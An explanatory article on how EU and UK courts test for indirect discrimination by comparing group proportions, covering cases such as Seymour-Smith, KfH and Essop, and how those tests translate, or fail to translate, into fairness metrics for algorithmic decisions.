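# Legal tests of indirect discrimination in EU and UK law as statistical conditions on algorithmic decisions

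## What indirect discrimination is and how group proportions are counted

Indirect discrimination is unlawful in the European Union and the United Kingdom. It occurs when the same rule applies to everybody, the rule puts people who share a protected characteristic at a disadvantage, and whoever applies the rule cannot justify it. A protected characteristic is a trait, such as sex, race or age, on which the law forbids discrimination. People who have the trait make up the protected group, and the people a court compares them with make up the comparison group.

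Courts have often tested for indirect discrimination by comparing the proportion of women a rule lets through with the proportion of men. Many organisations now use computer programs to make or prepare decisions about jobs, loans and benefits, and a program that scores every applicant by one formula looks a lot like what lawyers mean by a neutral rule. Researchers have therefore tried to turn the courts' comparison into metrics that a developer can compute from a dataset. How well that works depends on what a claimant has to prove and which proportions one counts.

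### Direct and indirect discrimination

Section 13 of the UK's *Equality Act 2010* (2010) defines direct discrimination as less favourable treatment because of a protected characteristic. An employer who turns down a candidate because she is a woman discriminates directly, whatever the motive. Sargeant and Magnusson (2025), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, stress that motive is irrelevant because much of the computer science literature bases its view of discrimination on American law, where intent matters more. They also warn developers that deleting the "sex" column from a dataset does not rule out direct discrimination, since a criterion that corresponds exactly to a protected characteristic can amount to direct discrimination too. UK courts have treated pregnancy and a statutory retirement age that differed between men and women as criteria of this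 kind.

Indirect discrimination concerns rules that have no exact link to a protected characteristic such as sex. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a police force that bars applicants shorter than 1.70 metres. The rule does not mention sex and some women are tall enough, so it is not direct discrimination, but it excludes a large majority of women. The Court of Justice of the EU, which interprets EU law for the national courts, introduced the concept in *Bilka-Kaufhaus*, a case about a company that gave only full-time workers access to its pension scheme. The Court held that where far more women than men work part-time, such a scheme discriminates on grounds of sex unless the employer can explain it by objective factors unrelated to sex.

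A defendant has much more room to answer a claim of indirect discrimination than one of direct discrimination. EU law allows only a few specific exceptions for direct discrimination, but it lets a defendant try to justify any neutral rule. UK law is similar, though the *Equality Act* also lets a defendant try to justify direct discrimination based on age.

### The directives and section 19

Most EU discrimination law is in four directives, which are laws that each member state has to write into its own legislation. Directive 2000/43 has the widest scope, covering racial and ethnic origin in employment, education, social protection, healthcare, and goods and services, including housing. Directive 2000/78 covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but only at work. Directive 2006/54 covers sex discrimination in employment and pay, and Directive 2004/113 covers it in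 goods and services. As Tobler (2022) explains in *Indirect discrimination under Directives 2000/43 and 2000/78*, the gaps have practical consequences. EU discrimination law applies to an insurer whose rules disadvantage customers of one sex or ethnic origin. If the same rules disadvantage older or disabled customers, they are protected only if their member state has chosen to pass its own legislation.

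Article 2 of the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000) defines indirect discrimination in terms of an "apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice", which lawyers shorten to PCP. A PCP can be a height limit, a shift pattern or a scoring formula. It is unlawful if it would put people of a given racial or ethnic origin at a "particular disadvantage" compared with others, unless it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving it. Because the definition uses the word "would", a claimant can rely on a rule's expected effect as well as on recorded harm.

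British law has nearly the same definition. The two bodies of law evolved in parallel while the UK was a member of the EU, and Sargeant and Magnusson describe them as still broadly the same. In section 19 of the *Equality Act* the definition has four limbs, for a claimant B and a defendant A:

- (a) A applies the PCP, or would apply it, to people who lack B's characteristic as well.
- (b) The PCP puts people who share B's characteristic at a particular disadvantage compared with people who do not, or would do so.
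- (c) B personally suffers that disadvantage, or would.
- (d) A cannot show that the PCP is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

Group statistics are relevant to limb (b). Limb (c) requires that the individual claimant be put at the disadvantage, so a woman of 1.80 metres has no claim against the police height limit, however many other women it excludes. The section applies to eight of the Act's nine protected characteristics, all except pregnancy and maternity.

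Since 1 January 2024, section 19A has also let people outside the protected group sue if they suffer substantively the same disadvantage. Under that wording, a man who is 1.65 metres tall could challenge a minimum height requirement that disadvantages women. He would still have to show that the requirement disadvantages women as a group, so his case would also depend on comparing the sexes.

### The order of a case

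A claimant begins by identifying the rule. The rule is not always obvious, because an employer may sift applications, set a test and hold interviews, and each stage has its own proportions.

The court then makes its comparison within the pool, meaning all the people to whom the rule applies. A badly chosen pool can hide the rule's effect. If the police counted only applicants, they would miss every short woman who read the advertisement and did not apply because of the height rule.

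The claimant has to make a prima facie case of particular disadvantage within the pool, that is, present enough evidence to make the defendant answer. Statistics are one way to do this. Recital 15 in the preamble to Directive 2000/43 leaves the assessment of the facts to national courts and other competent bodies, and adds that national rules may allow proof "by any means including on the basis of statistical evidence". Weerts and colleagues likewise describe the task as raising a reasonable suspicion that a disadvantage affects a protected group, with or without numbers. For example, a claimant doesn't need a survey to establish that a height limit excludes more women than men.

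A lopsided proportion is not always enough either. In *Horgan and Keegan*, a case Tobler recounts, the Irish state paid teachers hired from 2011 onwards less than their existing colleagues. About 70% of the teachers who started in 2011 were 25 or younger, while the existing staff were older, so the lower scale mostly affected young teachers. The Court of Justice nevertheless found no indirect age discrimination. The pay difference depended on the date of recruitment, and the average age at recruitment had been the same before and after the change, so the percentage did not connect the rule to age in the way the Court required.

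If the claimant makes out a prima facie case, Article 8 of Directive 2000/43 shifts the burden of proof to the defendant, who must prove that there was no breach. But making out that case can be hard, because the defendant often holds all the data. Galina Meister, whose case Tobler also describes, applied twice for a job in Germany for which she was undisputedly qualified. The company never invited her to an interview and refused to show her the file of the person it hired. The Court of Justice held that EU law gave her no specific right to that information, though it accepted that a refusal to disclose could undermine the purpose of the rule on burden of proof. A rejected applicant who wants to know how a scoring program treated the other applicants is in much the same position.

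The last step is objective justification, the defence that the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim.

### No fixed threshold

Neither the directives nor the *Equality Act* sets a numerical threshold for disadvantage. Weerts and colleagues write that if a developer asks what value a fairness metric should take for a system to be lawful, the answer will mostly be some variation of "it depends".

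American employment law has had a rough numerical threshold since the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (1978), set out the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Enforcement agencies divide the selection rate of each race, sex or ethnic group by the rate of the group with the highest rate. A result below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact", and one above 0.8 generally does not. The same paragraph of the Guidelines allows exceptions in both directions. A smaller difference can count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying. A larger one may not count if the numbers are small, or if a special recruiting drive has made the pool of minority or female candidates unrepresentative.

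The guidelines may not last. On 9 June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion that they are unlawful and unconstitutional, and the federal government's personnel office, OPM, has since removed references to them from its hiring regulations. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 to rescind its interpretive portions of the guidelines, effective January 2027. The opinion does not change the underlying statute, and private claims remain possible, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes. These developments do not directly affect Europe, but a software developer who treats 0.8 as a legal safe harbour is relying on a figure that never had that status in the EU or the UK and whose standing in the US is now in doubt.

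### Rates and shares

The arithmetic is simple, but it is easy to confuse one percentage with another. Suppose that 300 people apply for a training course, and that a selection rule produces these invented results:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Men | 90 | 110 | 200 |
| Total | 120 | 180 | 300 |

An outcome rate is the share of one group that gets a given outcome, so it is calculated within a single row of the table. The acceptance rate is 30% for women (30 out of 100) and 45% for men (90 out of 200). The difference is 15 percentage points, and the ratio is about 0.67 (30 divided by 45), which is below four-fifths.

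The difference and the ratio between two acceptance rates can lead to different verdicts. Rates of 80% and 95% are also 15 points apart, but their ratio is 0.84, which passes the American rule. The size of the pool matters as well. If men and women had the same underlying chance of acceptance, a gap of 15 points or more would occur by chance about once in eighty times in a pool of this size. If every number in the table were a tenth as large, with 3 of 10 women and 9 of 20 men accepted, the percentages would be the same, but chance could easily produce the gap.

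Researchers in algorithmic fairness call equal outcome rates between groups statistical parity. For a model that outputs probabilities, Sargeant and Magnusson define it as the same average prediction in every group. Conditional statistical parity requires equal rates between groups only among people who are alike in features that the decision-maker may legitimately consider, such as qualifications.

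A composition share, by contrast, is the share of people with a given outcome who belong to one group, so one reads it down a column. Women are 30 of the 120 accepted applicants, or 25%, and 70 of the 180 rejected applicants, or about 39%. "Women are 25% of those accepted" and "30% of women are accepted" are both true of the same table and easy to confuse. To interpret the 25%, readers also need to know that women were a third of the pool.

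Subtracting the two composition shares gives a gap of about 14 points, which is close to the 15-point gap in outcome rates only by coincidence. Suppose that only 20 women apply, the rule still accepts 30% of them, and the men's results do not change. Six women are accepted and 14 are rejected, so women make up 6.25% of the accepted and 11.3% of the rejected. The gap between the shares shrinks to 5 points, although each woman's chance of acceptance has not changed. With 200 women, the gap would be 16 points.

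A formula shows where the dependence comes from. Write *p* for the share of women in the pool, *w* and *m* for the acceptance rates of women and men, and *r* for the acceptance rate of the whole pool. Then

women's share of the rejected − women's share of the accepted = *p*(1 − *p*)(*m* − *w*) / [*r*(1 − *r*)]

For the table this is (1/3 × 2/3 × 0.15) / (0.4 × 0.6), or 0.139. If both sexes apply and the rule accepts some people and rejects others, the gap is zero exactly when the outcome rates are equal, and positive exactly when women do worse. The two methods therefore always identify the same group as worse off, but they can give very different measures of how much worse, especially when the protected group is small. A fixed cut-off on composition shares would then pass a rule that a cut-off on outcome rates would flag. This matters for conditional demographic disparity, a metric that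 researchers proposed for testing algorithms under EU law, because it uses composition shares.

The phrase "disadvantaged group" can also cause confusion because it has two meanings. In the legal literature on these metrics, it means everyone who gets the bad outcome, whatever their characteristics. In the table, that is the 180 rejected applicants, of whom 110 are men. In some software, it means the demographic group that fares worse, here the 100 women. Someone who combines a formula from a law article with code from a software library can therefore put the wrong people in the denominator.

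A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as "accept" and "reject", using patterns it has found in past examples. For a classifier, the columns of such a table can come from the outcomes recorded for past examples, called labels, or from the outcomes the trained classifier gives, called predictions.

Labels in training data may carry past discrimination into new decisions. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a British medical school that had more applicants than places in the 1980s and developed a program to help sort them. The program was trained on admission files from earlier years, when staff selected the students themselves. It discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background because it reproduced the staff's pattern of choices.

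## The two-year employment rule: Seymour-Smith and which group to count

From 1985 to 1999, employees in the United Kingdom generally needed two years' continuous service with an employer before they could claim unfair dismissal. Nicole Seymour-Smith and Laura Perez lost their jobs in May 1991, each after about fifteen months. The industrial tribunal would not hear their claims, so they challenged the rule as indirect sex discrimination, arguing that fewer women than men could satisfy it. The litigation lasted until 2000 and produced the guidance on comparing proportions that researchers have since tried to turn into a metric for algorithms.

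Before June 1985 the qualifying period had been one year at firms with 20 or more employees. The government doubled it to two years because it thought employers would recruit more readily if new staff could not sue them so soon. According to labour force surveys, among people who worked at least 16 hours a week in 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women had two years' service.

### The "best approach"

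The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, asked the Court of Justice how large a disparity a claimant had to show. Seymour-Smith and Perez argued that if the statistics covered the whole workforce and chance could not explain them, anything more than a minimal difference should be enough. The UK government argued that claimants should have to show a markedly different impact. The European Commission proposed a test of statistical significance, which would have favoured the claimants, because in a workforce of 18.73 million even a gap of a tenth of a percentage point is too large to attribute to chance.

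In *Regina v Secretary of State for Employment, ex parte Nicole Seymour-Smith* (1999), the European Court of Justice adopted none of these tests. It said in paragraph 59 that the "best approach" to comparing statistics is to compare the proportions of men in the workforce who can and cannot satisfy the requirement with the same proportions for women, which amounts to comparing outcome rates.

The same paragraph warns against simply counting the people affected, because that number depends on how many men and women have jobs. In 1985, men made up 61% of the workforce, so the rule left about 2.58 million men and 2.27 million women without protection. Those totals alone would suggest that the rule was harder on men.

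A national court then has to ask whether a "considerably smaller percentage" of women than men can satisfy the requirement. The Court of Justice did not put a number on "considerably", but it said that 68.9% of women against 77.4% of men did not appear, on the face of it, to meet the description. In paragraph 61 it accepted that a smaller gap could also point to discrimination if it lasted for many years and stayed "relatively constant", and left the national court to decide what to conclude from such figures.

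### Difference and ratio

The 1985 rates differ by 8.5 percentage points and have a ratio of 0.89, and the gap looks modest by either measure. But 31.1% of women and 22.6% of men did not qualify, a ratio of 1.38, so a woman was 38% more likely than a man to have no protection.

The surveys for later years, which the House of Lords had before it in 2000, give the following results:

| Year | Men qualifying | Women qualifying | Difference (points) | Ratio of qualifiers, women to men | Ratio of non-qualifiers, women to men |
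|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 77.4% | 68.9% | 8.5 | 0.89 | 1.38 |
| 1990 | 72.5% | 64.1% | 8.4 | 0.88 | 1.30 |
| 1991 | 74.5% | 67.4% | 7.1 | 0.90 | 1.28 |
| 1993 | 78.4% | 74.1% | 4.3 | 0.95 | 1.20 |

The difference between men's and women's rates is the same size whether one counts the people who qualify or the people who don't, but the ratio between the rates changes. The two ratios differ most when nearly everyone qualifies or nearly everyone doesn't. If 99% of men and 98% of women pass a check, women pass 0.99 times as often as men but fail twice as often. The same problem can arise with an automated fraud check that flags one customer in a hundred, and its owner could truthfully report either ratio.

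The choice of measure also affects whether a disparity counts as constant. Between 1985 and 1990, the difference between men's and women's qualification rates hardly changed, while the ratio of women's to men's non-qualification rates fell from 1.38 to 1.30.

A ratio of 0.89 would pass the American four-fifths rule. Dividing the men's rate of non-qualification by the women's instead gives 0.73, which would fail it. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) worry about this kind of choice. They argue that the flexibility of EU law is deliberate and valuable, but that it can also leave developers free to test a system with whichever fairness metric suits them best.

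### The House of Lords' ruling in 2000

The House of Lords gave the final ruling in *Secretary of State For Employment, Ex Parte Seymour Smith and Another* (2000), a year after the Court of Justice's judgment. By three votes to two, the judges held that the rule had a considerably greater adverse impact on women, but the government won because the same three judges found the rule justified. Accounts of the case often stop with the 1999 judgment, which leaves the impression that a gap of 8.5 points was too small.

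Lord Slynn, joined by Lord Steyn, saw no discrimination. He started from the Court of Justice's comment on the 1985 figures and noted that the ratio of women's qualifying rate to men's had risen slightly by 1991, from 89:100 to 90.5:100. He thought it would be odd if a rule that did not discriminate in 1985 had begun to do so after women's relative position improved. He did not think it necessary or helpful to look separately at those who failed to qualify.

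Lord Nicholls, supported by Lord Goff and Lord Jauncey, looked at the whole period from 1985 to 1991. He read paragraph 61 as requiring a considerable disparity in every case, not as creating a second kind of discrimination with a lower threshold. But a gap too small to be considerable if it were brief or erratic could be considerable if it lasted for years. For seven years, roughly nine women had qualified for every ten men across the whole national labour force. Lord Nicholls called the figures "borderline country" and accepted that different minds might reach different conclusions, but he would not dismiss them as inconsiderable.

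The Court of Appeal, which had also found for the women on this point, had been struck that 370,000 fewer women had protection in 1985 than it would have predicted. Assuming that women qualified at the same rate as the whole workforce, about 74%, gives roughly the same figure. About 5.4 million women would then have had protection, but only about 5 million did. Lord Slynn gave the number little weight because the Court of Justice had known of it and had not treated it as decisive.

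On justification, the lower courts had asked whether the government could prove that the two-year rule increased employment, and it could not. The Court of Justice set an easier test. A state had to show that its rule had a legitimate social aim unrelated to sex discrimination, and that it could reasonably consider the rule suitable for achieving that aim. "Mere generalisations" about encouraging recruitment were not enough. The government relied on reports in which small percentages of employers indicated that employment protection law might deter them from hiring, and Lord Nicholls accepted, "on balance", that this evidence made its view reasonable.

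He added that a rule can be lawful when a government introduces it and become unlawful later if the expected benefits never arrive. A government whose measure turns out to disadvantage women therefore has to monitor it, and the larger the disparity, the more diligence can be expected of it. Six years was not too long to wait in this case. The same reasoning seems to apply to a public body that adopts a scoring program based on a forecast and never checks the results.

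### Winners or losers

Lord Nicholls noticed an ambiguity in paragraph 59 of the Court of Justice's judgment. The paragraph appears to require two comparisons, one between the men and women who qualify and one between those who do not, but the court then used only the first. In earlier cases, including *Bilka-Kaufhaus*, the court had looked at who was in the disadvantaged group. Lord Nicholls left open which approach was right.

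The earlier cases often relied on a single composition share. In *Gerster*, a Bavarian civil servant complained about a rule that gave part-timers less credit for length of service, which could delay their promotion. Women made up 87% of the part-timers. The headnote on the legal database Lexploria describes the rule as "primarily affecting women" and needing objective justification. *Ingrid Rinner-Kuehn v Fww Spezial-Gebaudereinigung Gmbh and Co. Kg* concerned a German law that let employers withhold sick pay from part-timers, 89% of whom were women.

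These high percentages, though persuasive, don't account for the share of women among full-time workers. If 87% of the full-time civil servants had been women as well, men and women would have been equally likely to work part-time, and the rule would have had no disparate effect. A cut-off based on the share of women among those disadvantaged is even harder to defend. *Role of statistics and other data*, a section of the *Handbook on European non-discrimination law*, quotes Advocate General Léger, an adviser to the Court of Justice, who reasoned from the 89% in *Rinner-Kühn* that 60% would "probably be quite insufficient". Yet if women are 60% of those who lose out under a rule, they lose out six times as often as men when they are 20% of the workforce, but less often than men when they are 80% of it.

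Employers can use composition shares as well. In *Bilka-Kaufhaus*, the department store company that kept most part-timers out of its pension scheme pointed out that women received 81.3% of its pensions but made up 72% of its staff. Taken alone, these figures suggest that the scheme favoured women, but people already drawing a pension had joined the company long ago, and the figures do not show what proportion of the current female staff the scheme excluded. The Court's answer depended instead on whether a much lower proportion of women than of men worked full-time.

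In *Rutherford* (2006), the House of Lords again had to choose between counting winners and counting losers. UK law at the time denied unfair dismissal claims and redundancy pay to most people over 65. Two men who lost their jobs after 65 argued that the rule discriminated against men, because more men than women worked past that age. Nearly the whole workforce was under 65, so the percentages of men and women with protection were almost identical. The imbalance was much clearer within the small group without protection.

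The claimants lost, but the judges did not agree on a method. Some compared men and women across the whole workforce and found the difference too small. Lady Hale objected to including people who had no interest in the advantage at stake. She counted only those who wanted to keep their rights after 65, and the rule treated all of them alike, regardless of sex. Under her approach, the dispute is about who belongs in the pool rather than who wins or loses under the rule. This approach can also remove a disparity, because if everyone in the pool loses, there is no difference in outcomes to measure.

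### Negative dominance

One way to use both groups is to ask whether women are a majority of those who lose out under a rule and a minority of those who benefit. Wachter and colleagues call this test "negative dominance" and devote part of their article to its shortcomings. If D is the protected group's share of the disadvantaged group and A is its share of the advantaged group, the test is

D > 50% > A

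The test sounds reasonable when there are roughly as many men as women, but even then a meaningless difference can satisfy it. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for a loan, and the bank refuses 501 of the women and 499 of the men. Women are 50.1% of those refused and 49.9% of those accepted, so the bank's rule meets the test because of a difference of two people.

For a small minority, the problem is the reverse. A firm might have 110 employees, 10 of them from an ethnic minority, and use a scoring program to choose whom to dismiss. If the program selects all 10 minority employees and 11 of the other 100, the dismissal rates are 100% and 11%. But minority employees are only 10 of the 21 people dismissed, or 47.6%, so D is below one half and the program passes the test.

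A little algebra shows how much the test demands. Write *p* for the protected group's share of the pool, *f* for the proportion of that group who lose out, and *g* for the proportion of everyone else who do. The protected group is a majority of the losers only if

*f* / *g* > (1 − *p*) / *p*

With 10 minority employees out of 110, the right-hand side is 10, so a minority employee has to be more than ten times as likely to be dismissed as a majority employee. If the firm dismisses 10% or more of the majority, the test can't be met even if the firm dismisses every minority employee. The required ratio rises as the minority's share of the workforce falls.

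Seymour-Smith and Perez would also have failed if the test had required women to be a majority of those without protection. Women were 39% of the workforce in 1985, so women would have had to miss the two-year requirement at more than 1.56 times the rate of men. The actual ratio was 1.38, and women made up about 47% of those without protection and 36% of those with it.

### Overtime pay at a dialysis company

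The European Court of Justice directly considered the other condition, that the protected group must be a minority of the winners, in *KfH Kuratorium für Dialyse und Nierentransplantation* (2024). Under the collective agreement at KfH, which provides dialysis throughout Germany, staff earned a 30% overtime supplement only for hours beyond those of a full-time employee, whose normal week was 38.5 hours. Two part-time carers, one on 40% of full-time hours and the other on 80%, could therefore work well beyond their contracts without earning the supplement. They claimed discrimination both as part-timers and as women.

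KfH had more than 5,000 employees, and 76.96% of them were women. Women made up 84.74% of the part-timers and 68.20% of the full-timers. Germany's Federal Labour Court asked whether it could find indirect sex discrimination even though most full-timers were also women, or whether the full-timers had to include considerably more men than women.

The Court of Justice replied that no such condition exists. The directive's definition of indirect discrimination contains no numbers. National courts have to consider all the relevant qualitative evidence, including statistics. When statistics are available, the best method is to compare the proportion of men the rule affects with the proportion of women it affects.

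The judges noted, following the European Commission, that only 35% of the men appeared to work part-time and that the figure for women appeared to be considerably higher. They did not calculate the women's figure, but it can be derived from the staff figures. Part-timers were 52.78% of the workforce and 84.74% of them were women, so female part-timers were about 44.7% of all employees. Dividing that by women's 76.96% share of the workforce gives 58%.

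The overtime rule therefore disadvantaged 58% of women and 35% of men, a difference of 23 points. The other 42% of women and 65% of men worked full-time, a ratio of 0.64. This gap is much larger than the one in Seymour-Smith by any of the measures used for the two-year rule.

Negative dominance misses it because D is 84.7% and A is 68.2%, both above one half. With the men's figures unchanged, women would have become a minority of the full-timers only if fewer than one in five of them had worked full-time. Under this test, a rule in a mostly female workforce escapes a finding of disparity because most of the people it favours are women, as they would be under almost any rule. After *KfH*, a court in a sex discrimination case cannot require that women be a minority of the favoured group. The judgment doesn't address a minority too small to form most of the disadvantaged group, but the court's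 preferred method compares rates within each group, which would reveal the disparity at the firm with 110 employees.

KfH argued that the rule discouraged employers from ordering overtime, but the judges observed that it made extra hours cheaper when part-timers worked them. They also rejected the company's argument that paying part-timers the supplement earlier would be unfair to full-timers.

On 5 December 2024, the Federal Labour Court found indirect discrimination against women, according to Mondaq's *Overtime Pay for Part-Time Workers*. It awarded a claimant €250 in compensation as well as the additional time credit. The law firm FGvW reports that the court relied on women making up more than 90% of the part-timers covered by the agreement. Despite the discussion of method in Luxembourg, the German court therefore supported its finding with women's share of the disadvantaged group, much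 like the 87% in *Gerster*.

So many of these cases concern part-time work partly because European courts accept it as a basis for a claim. Kirat, Tambou and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, note that American courts have refused to apply their equivalent doctrine to part-time work. Metrics modelled on American case law may therefore miss a kind of rule that is central in Europe.

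### The statistics a claimant has to produce

A claimant's figures must cover only the people the rule disadvantages, who may be fewer than they first appear. The European Court of Justice's *Villar Láiz* (2019) concerned a Spanish pension formula that reduced a part-timer's contribution period in proportion to the hours worked and then multiplied the result by 1.5. Someone who had worked half-time got credit for 75% of the period, but someone who had worked at least two-thirds of full-time hours lost nothing, since two-thirds times 1.5 is one. The share of women among all part-timers is therefore measured over too large a group. According to a press release from the European Court of Justice (2019), EU law prohibited the formula if it put women at a particular disadvantage, as it would if it affected a significantly greater proportion of women than of men.

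In *Alcampo and Others* (2025), a European Court of Justice case, the figures proved nothing because of a mismatch of this kind. A Spanish supermarket cashier had reduced her hours to look after a child and then had an accident at work that left her permanently unable to do her job. The authorities calculated her pension from her reduced salary, which gave a basis of €8,341 a year instead of the €16,236 she claimed. The Spanish court pointed out that of 224,513 workers who had reduced their hours continuously from 2020 to 2022 under the same provision, 90.15% were women.

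That percentage is higher than the one in *Rinner-Kühn*, but the judges held that it did not establish a disadvantage for women. The pension rule appeared to apply to anyone on reduced hours, whatever the reason, and it harmed only those who became incapacitated by an accident at work during that time. Spain also said that for the first two years it treated parents who had cut their hours as if they still worked full-time. The rule therefore harmed only a small part of the 224,513, and nobody had shown how many of those harmed were women. The Court prefers to compare the proportions of male and female workers whom a rule disadvantages, and the data did not show those proportions either.

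Claimants often cannot get figures that precise. In *Schuch-Ghannadan* (2019), a researcher at an Austrian university challenged limits on successive fixed-term contracts that differed for full-time and part-time staff. As kliemt.blog (2020) recounts, she argued that the rules put women at a particular disadvantage because fewer women worked full-time, and the Court of Justice left it to the Austrian court to decide whether they adversely affected significantly more women than men. It also held that a claimant who has no access to specific statistics about the workers concerned, or can obtain them only with difficulty, may rely on general labour market data to make out a prima facie case.

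That concession still stands after *Alcampo*, but the case shows how easily general data can miss the relevant group. For a rejected job applicant, general figures may be enough to start a case if an employer's scoring program penalises something with a known link to sex, such as part-time work. They help much less if nobody can say which features of an application lowered the score.

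## The unexplained promotion test: Essop v Home Office

The Home Office, the British government department in charge of immigration, required staff to pass a Core Skills Assessment before seeking promotion to certain grades. Minority ethnic and older candidates passed much less often than white and younger ones, and nobody knew why. Essop, an immigration officer, and 48 colleagues, who had all failed the test at some point, claimed indirect discrimination on grounds of race or age. The UK Supreme Court had to decide whether claimants must explain a disparity before their employer has to justify it. Rejected applicants face the same difficulty when a scoring program gives one group lower scores and nobody can say which features of an application are responsible.

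### The results of the test

Everyone seeking a given grade took the same assessment, whatever the post, and those who passed then took a second test designed for the particular job.

The Home Office itself asked a firm of occupational psychologists, Pearn Kandola, to study the test's effects. The firm reported in February 2010 that minority ethnic and older candidates had lower pass rates, and a second firm, Tyzack Associates, confirmed the finding in May 2011. The Court of Appeal's judgment, reproduced in Employment Cases Update's *Home Office (UK Border Agency) v Essop & Ors* (2015), gives the minority ethnic pass rate as 40.3% of the white rate, and the rate for candidates aged 35 or over as 37.4% of the rate for younger ones.

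The 40.3% figure is the minority candidates' pass rate divided by the white candidates' pass rate, and the judgments do not give either rate. If half the white candidates passed, about 20% of minority candidates did, a gap of about 30 points, and minority candidates were about 60% more likely to fail. If only 10% of white candidates passed, about 4% of minority candidates did, a gap of about 6 points, and minority candidates were only about 7% more likely to fail.

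Pearn Kandola had a more detailed breakdown of ethnicity but put all non-white candidates into one group, because a larger sample gives more reliable results. It drew the age line at 35 because that split the candidates most evenly, into 698 younger and 628 older. The Home Office reserved the argument that "black and minority ethnic" is not a race, and that a disadvantage for the combined group need not extend to every ethnic group within it. The courts did not have to settle this. The *Equality Act* allows a racial group to comprise several distinct groups, but a combined figure can hide that one of them does as well as the white candidates, or much worse than the average.

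### No duty to explain the gap

The lower courts disagreed. An employment judge held in 2013 that each claimant had to prove why he or she had failed. The Employment Appeal Tribunal reversed that decision in 2014, and the Court of Appeal overturned the Tribunal's ruling in 2015. The Court of Appeal required the claimants to show why the test disadvantaged the group and that each of them had failed for the same reason, although it accepted that the statistics might be enough to shift the burden of proof to the Home Office.

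In the UK Supreme Court's *Essop and others v Home Office (UK Border Agency)* (2017), five judges unanimously found for the claimants. Lady Hale, who wrote the judgment, reviewed the definitions of indirect discrimination in British and EU law since 1975 and found none that expressly required an explanation of why a rule puts one group at a disadvantage. The explanation is often obvious, as with a height limit. But women have on average achieved lower chess grades than men, for no generally accepted reason, and a job that required a high chess grade would still disadvantage women.

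Indirect discrimination still requires causation, but the rule has to be a cause of the disadvantage. This differs from direct discrimination, where the protected characteristic has to be a cause of the treatment. The reason the rule affects one group more can be physical, like strength, or social, like the expectation that women will do most of the caring in a family. It can also be another of the employer's rules. It need not be unlawful or within the employer's control. Lady Hale described both the rule and this reason as "but for" causes, because removing either would remove the disadvantage. For example, women's shorter average height would not keep them out of a police force that had no height limit.

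The rule also does not have to harm everyone in the group. Many minority candidates passed the assessment, but Lady Hale considered this "neither here nor there" because a smaller proportion of them passed than of other candidates. If they had all failed, the test would have been closer to direct discrimination, because it would have been a proxy for race.

In *Essop*, Lady Hale called the causal link between rule and disadvantage the essential element of a claim, and wrote that "a correlation is not the same as a causal link". Tom Lowenthal, a barrister, went further than the judgment when he read it as letting claimants rely on "mere correlation", though his reading fairly describes the practical result. In his 2017 paper, *Essop v Home Office*, he argued that a duty to prove causation would make indirect discrimination virtually impossible to establish. The claimants in *Essop* could prove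 it easily because their figures were the results of the very rule they challenged. Somebody who fails a compulsory test can't be promoted, and once chance is ruled out, little besides the test could account for a gap in failure rates between groups. Causation is harder to prove from figures on average pay, because many rules and decisions may have contributed to them.

The Supreme Court sent the claims back to the employment tribunal without deciding whether the assessment was unlawful. The Home Office could still try to justify it.

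### Naeem and the choice of pool

The Supreme Court decided Essop together with a second appeal, brought by Mr Naeem, an imam who worked as a prison chaplain. Until 2002 the Prison Service had hired Muslim chaplains only by the session, because it believed there were too few Muslim prisoners to justify salaries. When Naeem joined the salaried pay scale in 2004, it took 17 years to reach the top. Many Christian chaplains had started long before 2002, and in April 2011 the average basic pay was £33,811 for Christian chaplains and £31,847 for Muslim chaplains.

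The Employment Appeal Tribunal found no indirect discrimination because it left everyone employed before 2002 out of the comparison, which removed the chaplains who had benefited most from the rule. The UK Supreme Court included all the chaplains in the pool. Lady Hale adopted guidance from Britain's equality regulator, the Equality and Human Rights Commission, that the pool should generally contain all the workers the rule affects, whether it helps or harms them, and nobody else. Identifying the rule therefore normally identifies the pool.

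Naeem won on that point but lost his appeal, because the employment tribunal had found that the pay scheme was justified while the Prison Service moved to a shorter scale.

The Court of Appeal had rejected his claim for another reason, which was that a late start date did not reflect anything peculiar to Muslims. Lady Hale replied that the same was true of almost any background reason, since there is nothing peculiar to womanhood in doing most of the childcare. The Court of Justice took a different approach in *Horgan and Keegan*, where it held that lower pay for recently hired teachers was not indirect age discrimination even though most of them were young. One difference is that the average age of recruits in Ireland had not changed, whereas the Prison Service's own hiring practice had caused Muslims to start later.

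### A score threshold as the rule

Suppose an employer's program gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100, and the employer rejects everyone below 60. The PCP is the requirement to score at least 60, and the pool is everyone the program scored. Any applicants removed by an earlier check would have to challenge that check, which has its own pool.

The employer might prefer to compare men and women with similar scores, which would show no disparity because a threshold treats equal scores alike. In Naeem, Lady Hale quoted Lord Justice Sedley's principle that the pool should not be drawn so that it incorporates the disputed condition. This principle rules out the employer's comparison.

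Comparing only applicants with similar qualifications is more defensible. Section 23 of the *Equality Act* requires "no material difference" between the circumstances of the people compared. In *Mr S Essop & Others v Home Office (UK Border Agency)* (2014), Mr Justice Langstaff of the Employment Appeal Tribunal left tribunals to decide which differences are material. He also warned against defining the groups so narrowly that their numbers shrink and the essential comparison disappears.

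A claimant who has the pass rates does not need to know how the model works. Langstaff quoted an example from the Equality and Human Rights Commission's code of practice, in which a consultancy finds that men tend to score lower than women on its psychometric tests. A man who complains can rely on the statistics without having to explain how the scores are connected to his sex. The same rule seems to apply to a model with thousands of inputs.

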